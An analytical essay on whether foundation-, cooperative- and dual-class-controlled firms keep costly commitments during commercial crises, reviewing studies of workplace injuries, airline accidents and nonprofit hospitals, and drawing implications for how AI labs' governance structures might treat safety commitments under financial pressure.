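# Do mission-controlled firms behave differently in a commercial crisis? Evidence from foundations, cooperatives and dual-class companies, and what it implies for AI labs

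## What mission control means and how a crisis tests it

Most large companies answer to shareholders who want a return on their money, but some answer to someone else. A charitable foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Workers elect the leadership of the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined. A mission controller is a person or body that can decide a firm's course and whose job is to serve a purpose other than shareholder return, such as medical research, steady work for the members or keeping the company alive.

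Such firms are much more common in some countries than in others. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) put Denmark's foundation-owned companies at 5 per cent of employment but half of all research and development and 70 per cent of stock market value. The United States has few, because since 1969 a punitive tax has deterred private foundations from holding, together with their insiders, more than 20 per cent of a company's voting stock. This is a large part of why so much of the evidence on foundations comes from Scandinavia.

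Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI labs, each give a non-commercial body the power to choose directors. Part of the case for trusting their safety commitments (promises to spend, test, wait or refuse in order to prevent harm, at a cost to the firm) depends on what that body would do once those promises became expensive to keep. Neither lab has yet been through a slump, so the evidence must come from older firms that have.

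### Who votes, who is paid, who can be removed

An enterprise foundation is a non-profit body with no owners that holds a controlling stake in a business. Under the European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a template for national legislators, it is a legal person with no members or shareholders. Its founder permanently gives up the assets and fixes its purpose, and its board acts for that purpose. At Novo Nordisk, as elsewhere, the foundation's board decides how the foundation votes and so has the main say over who sits on the company's board. The foundation can give away or reinvest the dividends on its shares but cannot distribute them to the people who run it. Outside investors receive dividends on their own shares.

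Hardly anyone can remove the controller. Foundation boards typically choose their own successors, though Thomsen notes that outsiders such as the founding family or the Royal Danish Academy of Arts and Sciences appoint some members in some foundations. A Danish government agency can replace a board but rarely does. It checks that the foundation obeys the law and its own charter, and has no say in ordinary business decisions. According to Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024), the Danish Business Authority reviews the registration of these foundations, while ordinary foundations need no approval. The founder's descendants cannot sell the holding because they can neither inherit nor divide it, as Thomsen points out in an article for the Carlsberg Foundation.

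A cooperative belongs to its members, who may be its workers, customers or suppliers and who usually have one vote each regardless of how much capital they put in. At Mondragon the members are mostly workers. They elect the governing council and can vote it out, and they share in the surplus that the firm does not keep as reserves. The members therefore control the firm and nobody outside can dismiss them, but they can change their minds. Thomsen distinguishes foundations from cooperatives, mutuals and family trusts by their irrevocability. A foundation normally ends only in bankruptcy, and its endowment cannot go back to its donors. Cooperatives also differ in that their mission is largely to look after the members who vote, which matters when money is short.

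Dual-class shares have unequal votes. If a founder owns 15 of every 100 shares, and those carry ten votes each while the other 85 carry one, the founder casts 150 votes out of 235, or 64 per cent. Meta has this kind of structure. Profit is divided by shares, so most of it goes to the other shareholders, who cannot remove the founder unless the company's charter makes the extra votes lapse. Foundations use dual-class shares too. The Wallenberg family's foundations in Sweden hold more than half the votes in the investment company Investor AB with 23 per cent of the capital. Extra votes let a founder protect a mission, but they give just as much power to a founder who has no mission or adopts a new one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces Anthropic's arrangements partly to companies of this kind.

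A public benefit corporation, such as the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, is close to the reverse, with a purpose but no controller. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Shareholders still vote, receive the profit and remove directors. Enforcement is weak because directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, and a decision meets the balancing requirement if it is informed, disinterested and not one that no person of sound judgment would approve. Only shareholders may sue over the balance, and only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The law therefore protects directors who put safety ahead of profit,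 but it gives nearly as much protection to directors who do the opposite, provided they can show they weighed the matter.

The last form is a trust with board seats, in which trustees choose some or all of a company's directors without owning the business in the usual sense. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board through shares that carry no right to profit, which goes to the other investors. It is less clear how the trustees themselves can be removed. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) writes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trustees pick their own successors, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new share classes as letting founders and employees together overrule them.

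### What a controller may protect

Any of these controllers may be trying to protect the firm's survival, the controller's own power over the firm, or the firm's commitments to others, such as jobs, research, grants and safe products. People who set up such structures tend to assume that these three aims are compatible, and in a good year they are. Profits pay for the research and the pensions, and the firm doesn't need new shareholders, so an observer learns nothing about which aim the controller would give up first.

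Suppose that a foundation holds 55 of a company's 100 shares, with one vote each, and the company needs cash quickly. Selling 40 new shares to investors would raise it, but the foundation's stake would drop to 55 out of 140, or 39 per cent. To keep its majority, the foundation can allow at most nine new shares. If that raises too little, it can accept the investors' money and lose its majority, refuse and have the company close laboratories or lay people off, or refuse, cut nothing and risk the company failing. Danish foundations used to avoid this choice by selling low-vote shares, but Thomsen reports that institutional investors have refused to buy new issues of them in recent decades. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) concede in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that reluctance to dilute ownership can leave foundation-owned firms short of capital.

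For many enterprise foundations, the company's survival is itself the mission. Thomsen and colleagues describe preserving the business as the foundations' most important goal, and Thomsen has written elsewhere that they usually combine business with philanthropy but give the business priority. The US Congress objected to this in 1969, worried that foundation managers would become so absorbed in making the company succeed that they neglected the charity. So when a foundation-owned firm survives a recession, the foundation has done what its charter requires, but we still don't know how it would have treated a promise to outsiders that conflicted with the company's survival. For an AI lab whose stated purpose is humanity's long-term benefit, survival is at best a means to that purpose, though people inside the lab will always be able to argue that it is an indispensable one.

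A single decision can also serve several aims. A company that keeps its engineers through a bad year may be honouring a promise, or it may just want them there when orders return. The informative cases are those where a controller sacrifices one aim for another, for example by selling control to save the firm, or by turning down capital that would have saved jobs.

### Three kinds of pressure

A commercial crisis is a fall in revenue, or a loss of access to capital, large enough to threaten a firm's plans or survival. The two often happen together, as they did in 2008, but they affect firms differently. When revenue falls, costs that made sense a year earlier no longer do, and the firm relies on its financial buffer (cash, unused credit and low debt) while it decides what to cut. A firm can lose access to capital even when its sales are healthy. If a loan falls due and no bank will renew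 it, a growing company can fail within weeks. An outsider with money can then set terms, which may include control of the firm.

Fear of falling behind rivals is a third kind of pressure, and it need not involve any shortage. The controller is reacting to a forecast that competitors will take the market, which may be mistaken or self-serving. A buffer helps much less here because time is scarce. A firm can use its savings to pay for safety tests through two years of poor sales, but not to recover the three months that a rival gained while the tests were running.

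Most research on mission-controlled firms concerns falling revenue and tight credit. AI labs have mainly faced a constant need for new capital and the fear of being overtaken. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand at Anthropic against roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power, and reads the company's filing as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Findings about how foundations treated their staff in 2009 apply only partly to that situation. They are better evidence of what a lab's controllers would do if customers or investors left.

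### How researchers compare firms across a crisis

The obvious way to find out whether mission control matters in a downturn is to look at how the two sorts of firm stood afterwards. That mixes up the effect of the crisis with differences that were there all along. Difference-in-differences, the standard remedy, compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same shock. Here is an invented example, with average numbers of employees per firm:

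| | 2007 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-owned firms | 1,000 | 970 | −30 |
| Other firms | 900 | 820 | −80 |

In 2009 the foundation-owned firms have 150 more employees per firm than the others, but the gap was already 100 before the crisis began. The 30 jobs that each foundation-owned firm cut don't show the effect of ownership on their own, because the other firms were cutting jobs too. The others cut 80 each, so the estimated difference in how the two groups responded is −30 − (−80) = 50 jobs per firm.

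The estimate assumes that both groups would have lost the same number of jobs if ownership made no difference, an assumption called parallel trends. Suppose the foundation-owned firms mostly made medicines and the others mostly made car parts. People keep buying insulin in a recession but put off buying cars, so the 50 jobs would reflect the difference between industries rather than the effect of ownership. Researchers try to avoid this problem by pairing each firm with one of similar size in the same industry, and by checking that employment in the two groups followed similar trends before the shock.

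Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, do this for the 2008 financial crisis. In simplified form their equation is

firm value = β₀ + β₁ × Foundation + β₂ × (Post × Foundation) + controls,

where firm value is Tobin's q (market value relative to the book value of assets), Foundation is 1 for a foundation-owned firm and 0 otherwise, and Post is 1 in 2009 and 2010. The controls include size, debt, industry, country and year. β₁ picks up the standing gap between the groups, the 100 employees of the example, and β₂ does the work of the 50.

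The crisis changed the firms' circumstances but not their owners, which is both the appeal of this design and its main limit. Thomsen explains that a clean test of ownership would need firms to change owners for reasons unrelated to their performance, which almost never happens because foundations keep their companies for decades. The coefficient β₂ can show that firms with foundations responded differently, but not whether the foundations were the reason. For example, if foundation-owned firms enter a recession with less debt, controlling for debt removes part of what a cautious owner contributes, while leaving it out credits the foundation with thrift that the founder may have had long before the foundation existed. I doubt that any statistical technique settles this, since both descriptions can be true of the same firm.

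### Selection, and the firms that are missing

Founders do not hand companies to foundations at random. Schröder and Thomsen say that founders of firms with stronger prospects are more likely to do it and that owners of failing firms rarely do. Family firms raise a similar selection problem, which BI Norwegian Business School describes as chicken-and-egg. Good family governance may make firms profitable, or profitable firms may stay in the family because they never had to sell shares to outsiders.

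Difference-in-differences removes part of this problem by subtracting any fixed profitability advantage the chosen firms always had. It does not help if the qualities that made a founder confident, such as a loyal market or a dull, dependable product, also made the firm better able to withstand recessions.

Schröder and Thomsen answer that the foundations in their sample have held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could foresee a company's fortunes that far ahead. This is partly convincing, because unusual profits tend to fade. But their data begin in 2001, so they exclude any foundation whose company had collapsed earlier, in 1985 for example. The sample could therefore favor strong companies even if founders had no foresight.

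This is survivorship bias, and a second invented example shows how large it can be. Ten cooperatives with 100 workers each enter a recession. Three fail, and the other seven each cut five jobs, so 335 of the 1,000 jobs are lost, about a third. A researcher who studies only the cooperatives still trading five years later finds that they lost 5 per cent of their jobs, and may conclude that cooperatives protect employment well.

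Survivorship bias favors whichever group loses more of its members. If ordinary companies fail more often than foundations, a sample of survivors makes the ordinary companies look better than they were and understates any advantage of the foundations.

The solution is to choose the firms before the trouble starts and follow all of them. Thomsen and colleagues started with a set of Danish firms in 2003, 394 of them owned by foundations, and tracked them to 2012. They recorded an exit when a firm stopped filing accounts and the register later showed it as inactive. Exits therefore include firms that failed, but also healthy firms that a competitor bought and absorbed. The opposite error, counting a firm as a success when its mission has failed, is harder to detect, because a company can go on filing accounts for decades after its controller has dropped the commitments it was set up to honour.

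## Why a mission controller might act differently, and what limits it

A controller may drop a costly commitment because it no longer wants to keep it or because the firm can no longer afford it. Outsiders see the same result either way, such as tests stopping or pensions shrinking. But a better charter or a more independent board can only help with the first problem, so it helps to assess the controller's willingness separately from the firm's ability to pay.

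### Profits that nobody can take home

Most thinking about willingness to act differently goes back to a 1980 article by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann on why non-profit firms exist. A non-profit can make a profit but cannot distribute it to the people who control it, and Hansmann treated this ban as its defining feature. The ban matters most where customers cannot check what they have bought, which Hansmann called contract failure. For example, parents who pay a nursery in advance cannot easily tell whether it hires competent staff. An owner who pockets whatever the nursery saves is tempted to hire cheaper people. The manager of a non-profit is less tempted, so parents may reasonably prefer the non-profit. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) cites nursing homes, where for-profit homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm, than non-profit ones.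 An AI lab's safety work is similarly hard to check, because outsiders can read the test results without knowing how hard the lab looked for problems.

Glaeser and Shleifer turned Hansmann's idea into a simple model. A seller first decides whether the firm will be a non-profit, then sells one unit of a good at a price P, and only afterwards chooses its quality, q. Quality costs c(q), and each further improvement costs more than the last. No court can verify quality, so the customer cannot sue. What restrains the seller is b, the non-cash cost of each unit by which quality falls short of the full standard Q. This cost may be a damaged reputation or simply a bad conscience. The owner of a for-profit firm therefore ends up with

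P − c(q) − b(Q − q).

Because the customer has already paid P, the seller improves quality only until the cost of a little more, c′(q), equals the b that it saves.

The seller in a non-profit faces the same b but cannot take the surplus as cash. It has to go on perquisites such as better offices or longer holidays, and the seller values a unit of money spent that way at d, which is less than 1. The payoff becomes

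d × [P − c(q)] − b(Q − q).

The non-profit seller gains only d from each unit of money it saves by skimping, so it improves the product until d × c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d. Since d is below 1, b/d is larger than b and quality is higher. Suppose quality costs q²/2, so that c′(q) = q, with b = 6 and d = 0.6. The for-profit seller then delivers quality of 6, while the equally conscientious non-profit seller delivers 10, only because it gains less by cutting corners.

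Customers foresee this and pay the non-profit more, so even a selfish founder may choose to give up the right to profits. In the model, the founder gains from doing so when customers care enough about the quality they cannot check.

The formula also implies that if b is zero, quality is zero however small d is. Banning the distribution of profit weakens the temptation to break a promise, but somebody still has to mind about breaking it. And d may be close to 1 for some mission controllers. Some foundations own a company mainly for its dividends (income-generating control) rather than to steer its conduct (socially oriented control). Their board members cannot enrich themselves, but a million saved on product testing becomes another million for, say, cancer research, and they may want that money as keenly as any shareholder would. In a company whose trustees own no shares but whose executives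 do, d has no single value.

### Does the theory hold up?

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare a non-profit manager's personal gain from cheating with a for-profit manager's. The model gives both sellers the same b, but a non-profit manager may also have less to lose, with no share price to fall and no owners to answer to. If b were 3 for the non-profit manager and 6 for the for-profit owner, the non-profit would deliver quality of 3/0.6 = 5, below the for-profit's 6. Whether a mission controller keeps its promises better than a shareholder then depends on who can embarrass or dismiss it, as well as on what it may do with the profits.

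Other critics think the theory explains too little. Hwang and Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) describes contract failure as the leading economic theory of non-profit enterprise, but the world has changed since 1980. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) points out that university rankings now give students plenty of information, while dental practices, whose patients know little about what they are buying, are mostly for-profit. Customers can judge a jacket quite well, yet the clothing company Patagonia has non-profit owners. The alternative explanation is that a purpose can itself make a firm more productive, and Hwang and Lund add that non-profit ownership may make it more stable.

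Some evidence also supports Hansmann's explanation. Schröder and Thomsen find that foundation ownership is associated with stronger performance in industries such as the life sciences, where outsiders struggle to judge quality. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different safeguards for a firm in trouble. If the purpose motivates the staff, the firm loses some of its best people when it abandons that purpose, which raises b. This safeguard lasts only while the staff believe in the purpose.

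### What a fall in income does to willingness

Nothing in the two conditions above depends on the price, so a seller in this version of the model would deliver the same quality in a bad year as in a good one. Glaeser and Shleifer drop that feature later in the paper. They assume instead that perquisites satisfy less and less as they pile up, since a second office refurbishment is worth less than the first. The fixed value d gives way to V′(Y), the value of one more unit of perquisites when the firm's net income is Y, and the non-profit's condition becomes

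c′(q) × V′(Y) = b.

When a non-profit's income is high, an extra unit of money is worth little to its managers, so they have less reason to cut quality. When income falls, the value of that extra unit, V′(Y), rises and quality drops. Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain why donors make unrestricted gifts to non-profits. A gift makes extra income matter less to the managers, and the product improves. An unrestricted gift to a for-profit firm has no such effect, because its owner values the next unit of cash almost as much as the last.

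In a slump, a non-profit's quality can fall more than a for-profit's and still be higher. If lower income raises V′(Y) from 0.6 to 0.8 in the earlier example, the non-profit's quality falls from 10 to 7.5, while the for-profit's stays at 6. Customers would still be better off with the non-profit, but a difference-in-differences study would find that it had responded worse to the crisis by 2.5 units. Reporting only the change or only the level would mislead readers about such a market.

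However, the for-profit firm's steadiness is unrealistic. It requires an owner who always values cash the same amount, which Glaeser and Shleifer admit is too strong an assumption, and a firm that can always fund c(q).

Donors can replace some of the income a non-profit loses. In the model, donations fall by one unit for every unit the organisation earns elsewhere, so they should rise again when other income disappears. Harvard and Yale relied mostly on state money until the early nineteenth century and turned to private donors only after the states stopped funding them. A company that sells insulin or software has no donors to make up lost income, even if a foundation owns it.

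The commitment also depends on the controller being unable to convert the firm to an ordinary company and collect the profits. US law restricts such conversions but does not prevent them, and both high profits and a shrinking surplus can make them tempting. Glaeser and Shleifer's model implies that very profitable firms find non-profit status unattractive, because perks are a poor way to enjoy a large surplus. They also argue that doctors favour non-profit hospitals for the pay, benefits and research that a surplus can fund, and that this reason weakens as the surplus shrinks. They point to the many American non-profit hospitals that converted when managed-care insurers reduced their revenue.

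### Whether the firm can pay

Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and spends 5 on safety and 85 on everything else. A slump then cuts its revenue to 80, and the managers cut other costs only to 78, because rent and salaries fall more slowly than sales.

| | Before | During the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 80 |
| Other costs | 85 | 78 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |
| Surplus or loss | 10 | −3 |

The firm now loses 3 a year. With a financial buffer of 6, it can keep its whole safety budget for two years and hope that sales recover. Without one, it must either cut the safety budget by three-fifths, to 2, or raise 3 in new capital every year. The buffer is less than eight months of the old surplus, but the firm had to save it before the slump, when shareholders would have been happy to receive it as a dividend.

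The result depends heavily on how deep the slump is. At a revenue of 76, with other costs unchanged, the firm loses 7 a year and the same buffer is gone in about ten months. Even if it spent nothing on safety, it would still lose 2 a year. Some commitments also have costs that don't appear in the budget. A promise to delay a product until testers have finished might cost 4 in lost sales. That would reduce the surplus from 10 to 6 before the slump, which few people would notice, but it would increase the loss from 3 to 7 in the milder slump.

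Even a firm with no buffer has some choice, because the safety budget of 3 is less than 4 per cent of its other costs, which total 78. Managers who say they could not afford the safety budget usually mean that they thought everything in the 78 was more important, and sometimes they are right. A buffer of 6 makes it possible for a firm to keep its promise on safety, but its managers can still cut safety and save the 6 for an emergency they take more seriously.

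### Why new capital is harder to find

Part of the difficulty comes from the ban on distributing profits, which also makes non-profits trustworthy. Fama and Jensen (1983) start from residual claims, the rights to whatever is left after a firm has paid its bills. Shareholders hold these rights in an ordinary company, but nobody holds them in a non-profit. This protects donors, because no owner can pocket their gifts. But it also means that a non-profit has no shares to sell when it needs money to cover a loss, and that it can't spread its risk among thousands of shareholders who each own small pieces of many firms. As Schröder and Thomsen summarise the argument, this puts commercial non-profits at a disadvantage to listed companies.

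An enterprise foundation partly avoids this problem, because its company can sell shares until the foundation's majority is at risk. But the foundation tends to have most of its wealth in that one company. A pension fund that owns 500 companies can rescue one with income from the other 499, whereas a foundation that owns a single company loses its dividend income just when that company needs rescuing.

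Fama and Jensen later qualified the view that non-profits avoid risk. Their 1985 paper, *Organizational forms and investment decisions*, concludes that economists can model the investment decisions of non-profits, like those of listed companies, as maximising market value, but that this does not generally work for partnerships and closely held companies. A plausible reason is that partners and family owners have their own savings in the firm, whereas a university's trustees do not. If so, a foundation's board has less reason than a founding family to turn down a risky but worthwhile investment. A shortage of capital limits the foundation more than fear of losing it.

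The ban on distribution can also help a firm build up a buffer, because profits that can't be paid out tend to stay in the firm. Glaeser and Shleifer cite evidence that non-profit hospitals in California saved an increase in government payments instead of spending it, and Danish foundation-owned companies rely less on debt than their peers. But Glaeser and Shleifer also describe non-profits that deliberately keep themselves short of cash, because donors prefer to give where the money makes a difference. Large reserves can also be misused, because managers can spend them without asking anyone, whether on safety tests or on a failing division that the chief executive likes.

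### Rival predictions for a bad year

Agency theory, which studies managers who spend other people's money, predicts that a mission-controlled firm will react slowly when sales fall. Fama and Jensen point out that nobody can buy a non-profit and replace its managers, though they regard donors who sit on the board unpaid as a partial substitute for shareholders. Schröder and Thomsen add that the directors of enterprise foundations earn no more when the company does well, so they have little incentive to press its managers. On this view, the firm keeps its promises for a while, but only because it is slow to change anything, including units that it should have closed.

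Schröder and Thomsen also set out the opposing case. An owner that will never sell can make long-term bargains that no contract could spell out. For example, an engineer may spend years mastering a machine that only one company uses if she trusts the company not to dismiss its engineers in the first bad year. On this account, the firm accepts lower profits in a slump, protects the people who relied on it and cuts elsewhere. It benefits later because those people have stayed and are still willing to make such investments.

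Evidence from normal times makes it harder to argue, as in the most pessimistic version of agency theory, that weak outside discipline always harms a company's performance. Schröder and Thomsen found that the stock market reacted better to acquisitions by foundation-owned companies than to those by other companies, although they had expected less closely monitored managers to make worse deals. They also found that unlisted foundation-owned companies were more profitable and invested more than listed ones, although they had expected monitoring by outside shareholders to give the listed ones an advantage. Selection may explain both results.

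Research on family firms suggests a third possibility, that controllers mainly want to stay in control. In *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms*, Gomez-Mejia, Haynes and colleagues (2007) studied 1,237 family-owned olive oil mills in southern Spain over 54 years. Each mill could join a cooperative, which lowered its business risk but ended the family's control. Staying independent greatly increased the danger of failure or poor results. The families were willing to accept that danger to keep control, but they avoided ventures, such as new products, that could have made their results more volatile. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues explain this by socioemotional wealth, meaning the identity, influence and sense of dynasty that a family gets from its firm. They expected this attachment to be strongest while the founding family still owned and ran the business.

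The choice was unusually clear, because joining the cooperative offered security but meant giving up control. The families' motive for staying independent is less certain. A family that runs a mill also draws salaries from it and employs relatives, and it may not trust the cooperative to pay a fair price. These reasons have little to do with emotion. The distinction hardly matters for a safety commitment, because a controller who wants to keep a salary and one who wants to preserve the family name will both resist an investor who wants votes.

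Later work complicates the pattern. *Best Among the Worst or Worst Among the Best* (Gómez-Mejía, Chirico and colleagues, 2022) found, in a matched sample of Swedish firms, that family firms earned higher returns from risk-taking than other firms when in financial distress, and lower returns otherwise. Bankruptcy ends a family's control just as a sale does, which may make the family think harder about which risks to take. *Are family owners willing to risk "rocking the boat"* (Gómez-Mejía, Chirico and colleagues, 2025) proposes that some families seek risk and others avoid it, depending on whether they see the world as fixed or as something they can change. Both refinements are sensible, but a theory that allows for both bold and cautious families needs to specify in advance which to expect.

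### What would tell them apart

Commitment and weak discipline both lead to fewer cuts in a slump, so counting jobs or safety staff will not distinguish them. Comparing what the firm protected with what it had promised is more useful. Keeping the safety team while closing the executive dining room suggests commitment, whereas weak discipline is the better explanation if the firm keeps both. Its performance in the following years also helps, since a firm that was merely slow to cut should come out of the slump weaker than its rivals.

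Commitment is harder to separate from a desire for control, because control may be the controller's only way to protect the commitment. The revealing case is a firm with no financial buffer and an investor willing to fund it. Suppose the firm losing 3 a year gets an offer of 9, enough to cover three years of losses, in exchange for a majority of the votes.

| What drives the controller | Safety budget of 5 | Offer of 9 for a majority of votes | Some years later |
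|---|---|---|---|
| Weak discipline | Survives for a time, along with everything else | The board delays until the terms get worse | Weaker than rivals |
| Long-term commitment | Survives while other costs fall | Accepts only if the terms protect the safety budget | Level with rivals or ahead |
| Keeping control | Falls to 2 if that avoids the sale | Refuses | Still in charge, with a higher risk of failure |

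A refusal alone proves little, because a founder who loves power and a trustee who fears for the mission would both refuse. The next budget is more informative. If the controller refuses the money and then cuts safety to 2, it has kept its votes by giving up the commitment. If it refuses and takes the 3 from the other 78, it has at least kept the commitment by cutting other spending. A committed controller could also accept the offer, provided it bargains for the safety budget and not only for its own board seat.

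Few firms reach this point. Those with large financial buffers can wait out the slump without an investor, and they probably make up much of any sample of well-run foundation-owned companies. The average result in such a sample therefore mostly reflects controllers who never had to choose between keeping their votes and keeping their promises.

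## What gets cut when ordinary firms and nonprofit hospitals run short of money

A foundation-owned company that cuts its safety budget in a recession may only be doing what any other company with the same finances would do, so judging it fairly requires knowing how ordinary companies behave when money is short. Most of the research on this is American, and much of it covers outcomes that regulators already count, such as workplace injuries and airline accidents.

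### Injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched a federal survey of workplace injuries to the accounts of 2,251 listed US companies, covering 25,380 workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22 per cent of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6 per cent more injuries per hour worked the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 per cent. In industries that rely heavily on buildings and machinery, the increase in all injuries was 7.7 per cent.

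These figures compare each workplace with itself in other years, so they don't just reflect dangerous industries borrowing more. Injuries followed the debt by a year or two and did not precede it, which makes it less likely that the accidents caused the borrowing. The 5.6 per cent effect is modest but larger than existing estimates of how much injury rates change when a government inspection ends in a fine or a plant unionises.

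Debt could still be a sign of something else, such as bad management, that also causes accidents. The same paper therefore examines three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 a tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35. In 2008 some companies had large loans falling due just as banks stopped lending. Throughout the decade, swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil producers could spend on their other businesses. Cohn and Wardlaw used difference-in-differences to compare the affected workplaces with similar ones elsewhere. Injuries fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow changes injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent.

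That range is an extrapolation, because the tax holiday and the maturing loans each moved cash flow by less than a third of a standard deviation. The actual changes in injuries were closer to 2 to 4 per cent. The oil comparison rests on only 19 affected companies. In the 2008 comparison, injuries in the two groups were following different trends before the crisis, which undermines the central assumption of the method. The result mostly held when the researchers rematched the workplaces in several ways, including on those earlier trends. Three imperfect tests that agree are fairly persuasive, because a hidden flaw would have to bias all of them in the same direction.

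One result fits less well. For any given workplace, injuries in ordinary years were related to the company's debt but not to how much cash it held or earned. Low debt therefore has the best support here of the parts of a financial buffer, probably because interest is due on a fixed date and safety spending isn't. Wardlaw told Canadian Occupational Safety, in *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, that companies short of cash often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". Lenders can also press for lower costs directly. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety gets worse after a company breaks the terms of a loan, which gives its creditors more say over how it operates.

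Given US tax law, hardly any of these companies would have been controlled by a foundation, so their injury rates are a baseline and can't be used to estimate the rates in foundation-owned firms.

### Airlines, and the reverse finding

Airlines are a useful test because serious accidents are almost impossible to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and related each year's accidents to the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42, or one fewer in every four million departures.

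The estimate for the whole group is imprecise because accidents are rare. When Rose compared each airline with its own long-run record, the effect was larger and clearer, which counts against the idea that some airlines simply have good managers who produce both profits and safety. The link was strongest at the smallest airlines, and the largest showed no clear link. The difference between small and large airlines was sharper for incidents, meaning hazards that stop short of an accident, which the study covers from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, an extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents, while at large airlines higher profits went with more reports. Incident reports are weaker evidence, because a careful airline may report more of its own mistakes.

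Service can suffer as well as safety. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing*, measured lost baggage and late flights at US airlines and found that quality fell when an airline was in financial distress. Formal bankruptcy affected quality differently, which is plausible because a US airline in bankruptcy can keep flying while a court holds off its creditors, leaving it some of the money that would have gone to lenders. Passengers notice lost bags immediately, so distressed airlines were giving up future bookings to save cash.

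The main contrary finding also comes from airlines. Madsen studied 133 of them between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. An accident was 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent by which an airline's results were above or below its profit goal.

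According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, Caskey and Ozel found higher workplace injury rates at companies that just met or slightly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at those that comfortably beat them or missed them completely. A manager who is a little short of a target can reach it by postponing maintenance, but this doesn't help if the target is far out of reach.

This need not contradict the earlier airline results. Rose fitted a single slope to each group of airlines, so the method could not have detected a reversal in very bad years, which are rare anyway. An airline in deep trouble may also fly fewer routes or attract more inspectors, and either would reduce accidents even if its managers' attitude to safety had not changed. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about assuming that the worst crises produce the worst cuts. The temptation to cut may be strongest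 when a small saving decides whether a firm succeeds or fails, as it can for a company trying to release a product a few weeks before its rival.

### Nonprofit hospitals after the 2008 crash

Nonprofit hospitals have a mission and no shareholders, and those in the United States often hold large investments. Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2017), in *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks*, studied what these hospitals did after the 2008 crash. In the years before it, their investments earned the equivalent of 1.7 per cent of operating costs, on top of 2.8 per cent from everything else. In 2008, a quarter of the hospitals that did not belong to a chain lost at least 7.9 per cent on their investments, while another quarter made a small gain.

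How much each hospital lost depended on how it had invested its money and had little to do with the local economy. That let the researchers compare hospitals with large and small losses, using data from 2003 to 2011.

A hospital run purely for profit should not raise prices or close units when its investments lose value, because it already charges the most profitable price and has closed any unit that loses money. Only a hospital that has been giving something away can respond by giving less. The study therefore looked at four things a nonprofit might have been giving away. It analyzed separately a small group of hospitals with strong bargaining power, namely nationally ranked ones and the main teaching hospitals of medical schools.

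| After a larger investment loss | Average nonprofit hospital | Ranked and teaching hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Prices for patients outside Medicare, the federal scheme for the elderly | No clear change | Higher than their earlier trend implied |
| Cost of treatment per patient | No clear change | No clear change |
| Care that patients never pay for | No clear change | Possibly lower |
| Unprofitable services | Fewer | Too few hospitals to tell |

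The unprofitable services were trauma care, emergency psychiatric care, and drug and alcohol treatment. At a hospital with an average loss, the share of these three on offer fell by two percentage points. The average hospital had offered only a little over a third of them, so roughly one in eighteen disappeared. There was no similar fall in three profitable services: heart surgery, a procedure for opening blocked arteries, and shock-wave treatment for kidney stones.

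Prices hardly moved at most hospitals. The best estimate is that a loss worth 1 per cent of operating costs raised prices by 0.1 per cent. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a rise that small would take about 16 years to recover the loss. Ranked and teaching hospitals, which make up less than a tenth of hospitals and treat less than a fifth of patients, behaved differently. Those that later lost the most had been lowering their prices relative to the others before 2008, and then they stopped. That change would recover their losses in a little over two years. Dranove and colleagues ran many tests, so some false positives are likely. After a correction for this, the cuts in unprofitable services remain statistically significant but the price rises do not.

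Universities had also lost money, and they too cut back instead of charging more. Research cited by Dranove and colleagues found that an endowment loss worth 10 per cent of a university's budget reduced the number of tenure-track academics by about 3 per cent in the same year and by about a further 6 per cent in the next. Tuition fees did not rise more than usual.

These results support part of Glaeser and Shleifer's prediction that a nonprofit gives less when its income falls. Spending per patient, the study's measure of treatment quality, held steady, but the hospitals stopped treating some kinds of patient. The study has no for-profit comparison group, so it can't show whether a for-profit owner would have done better or worse.

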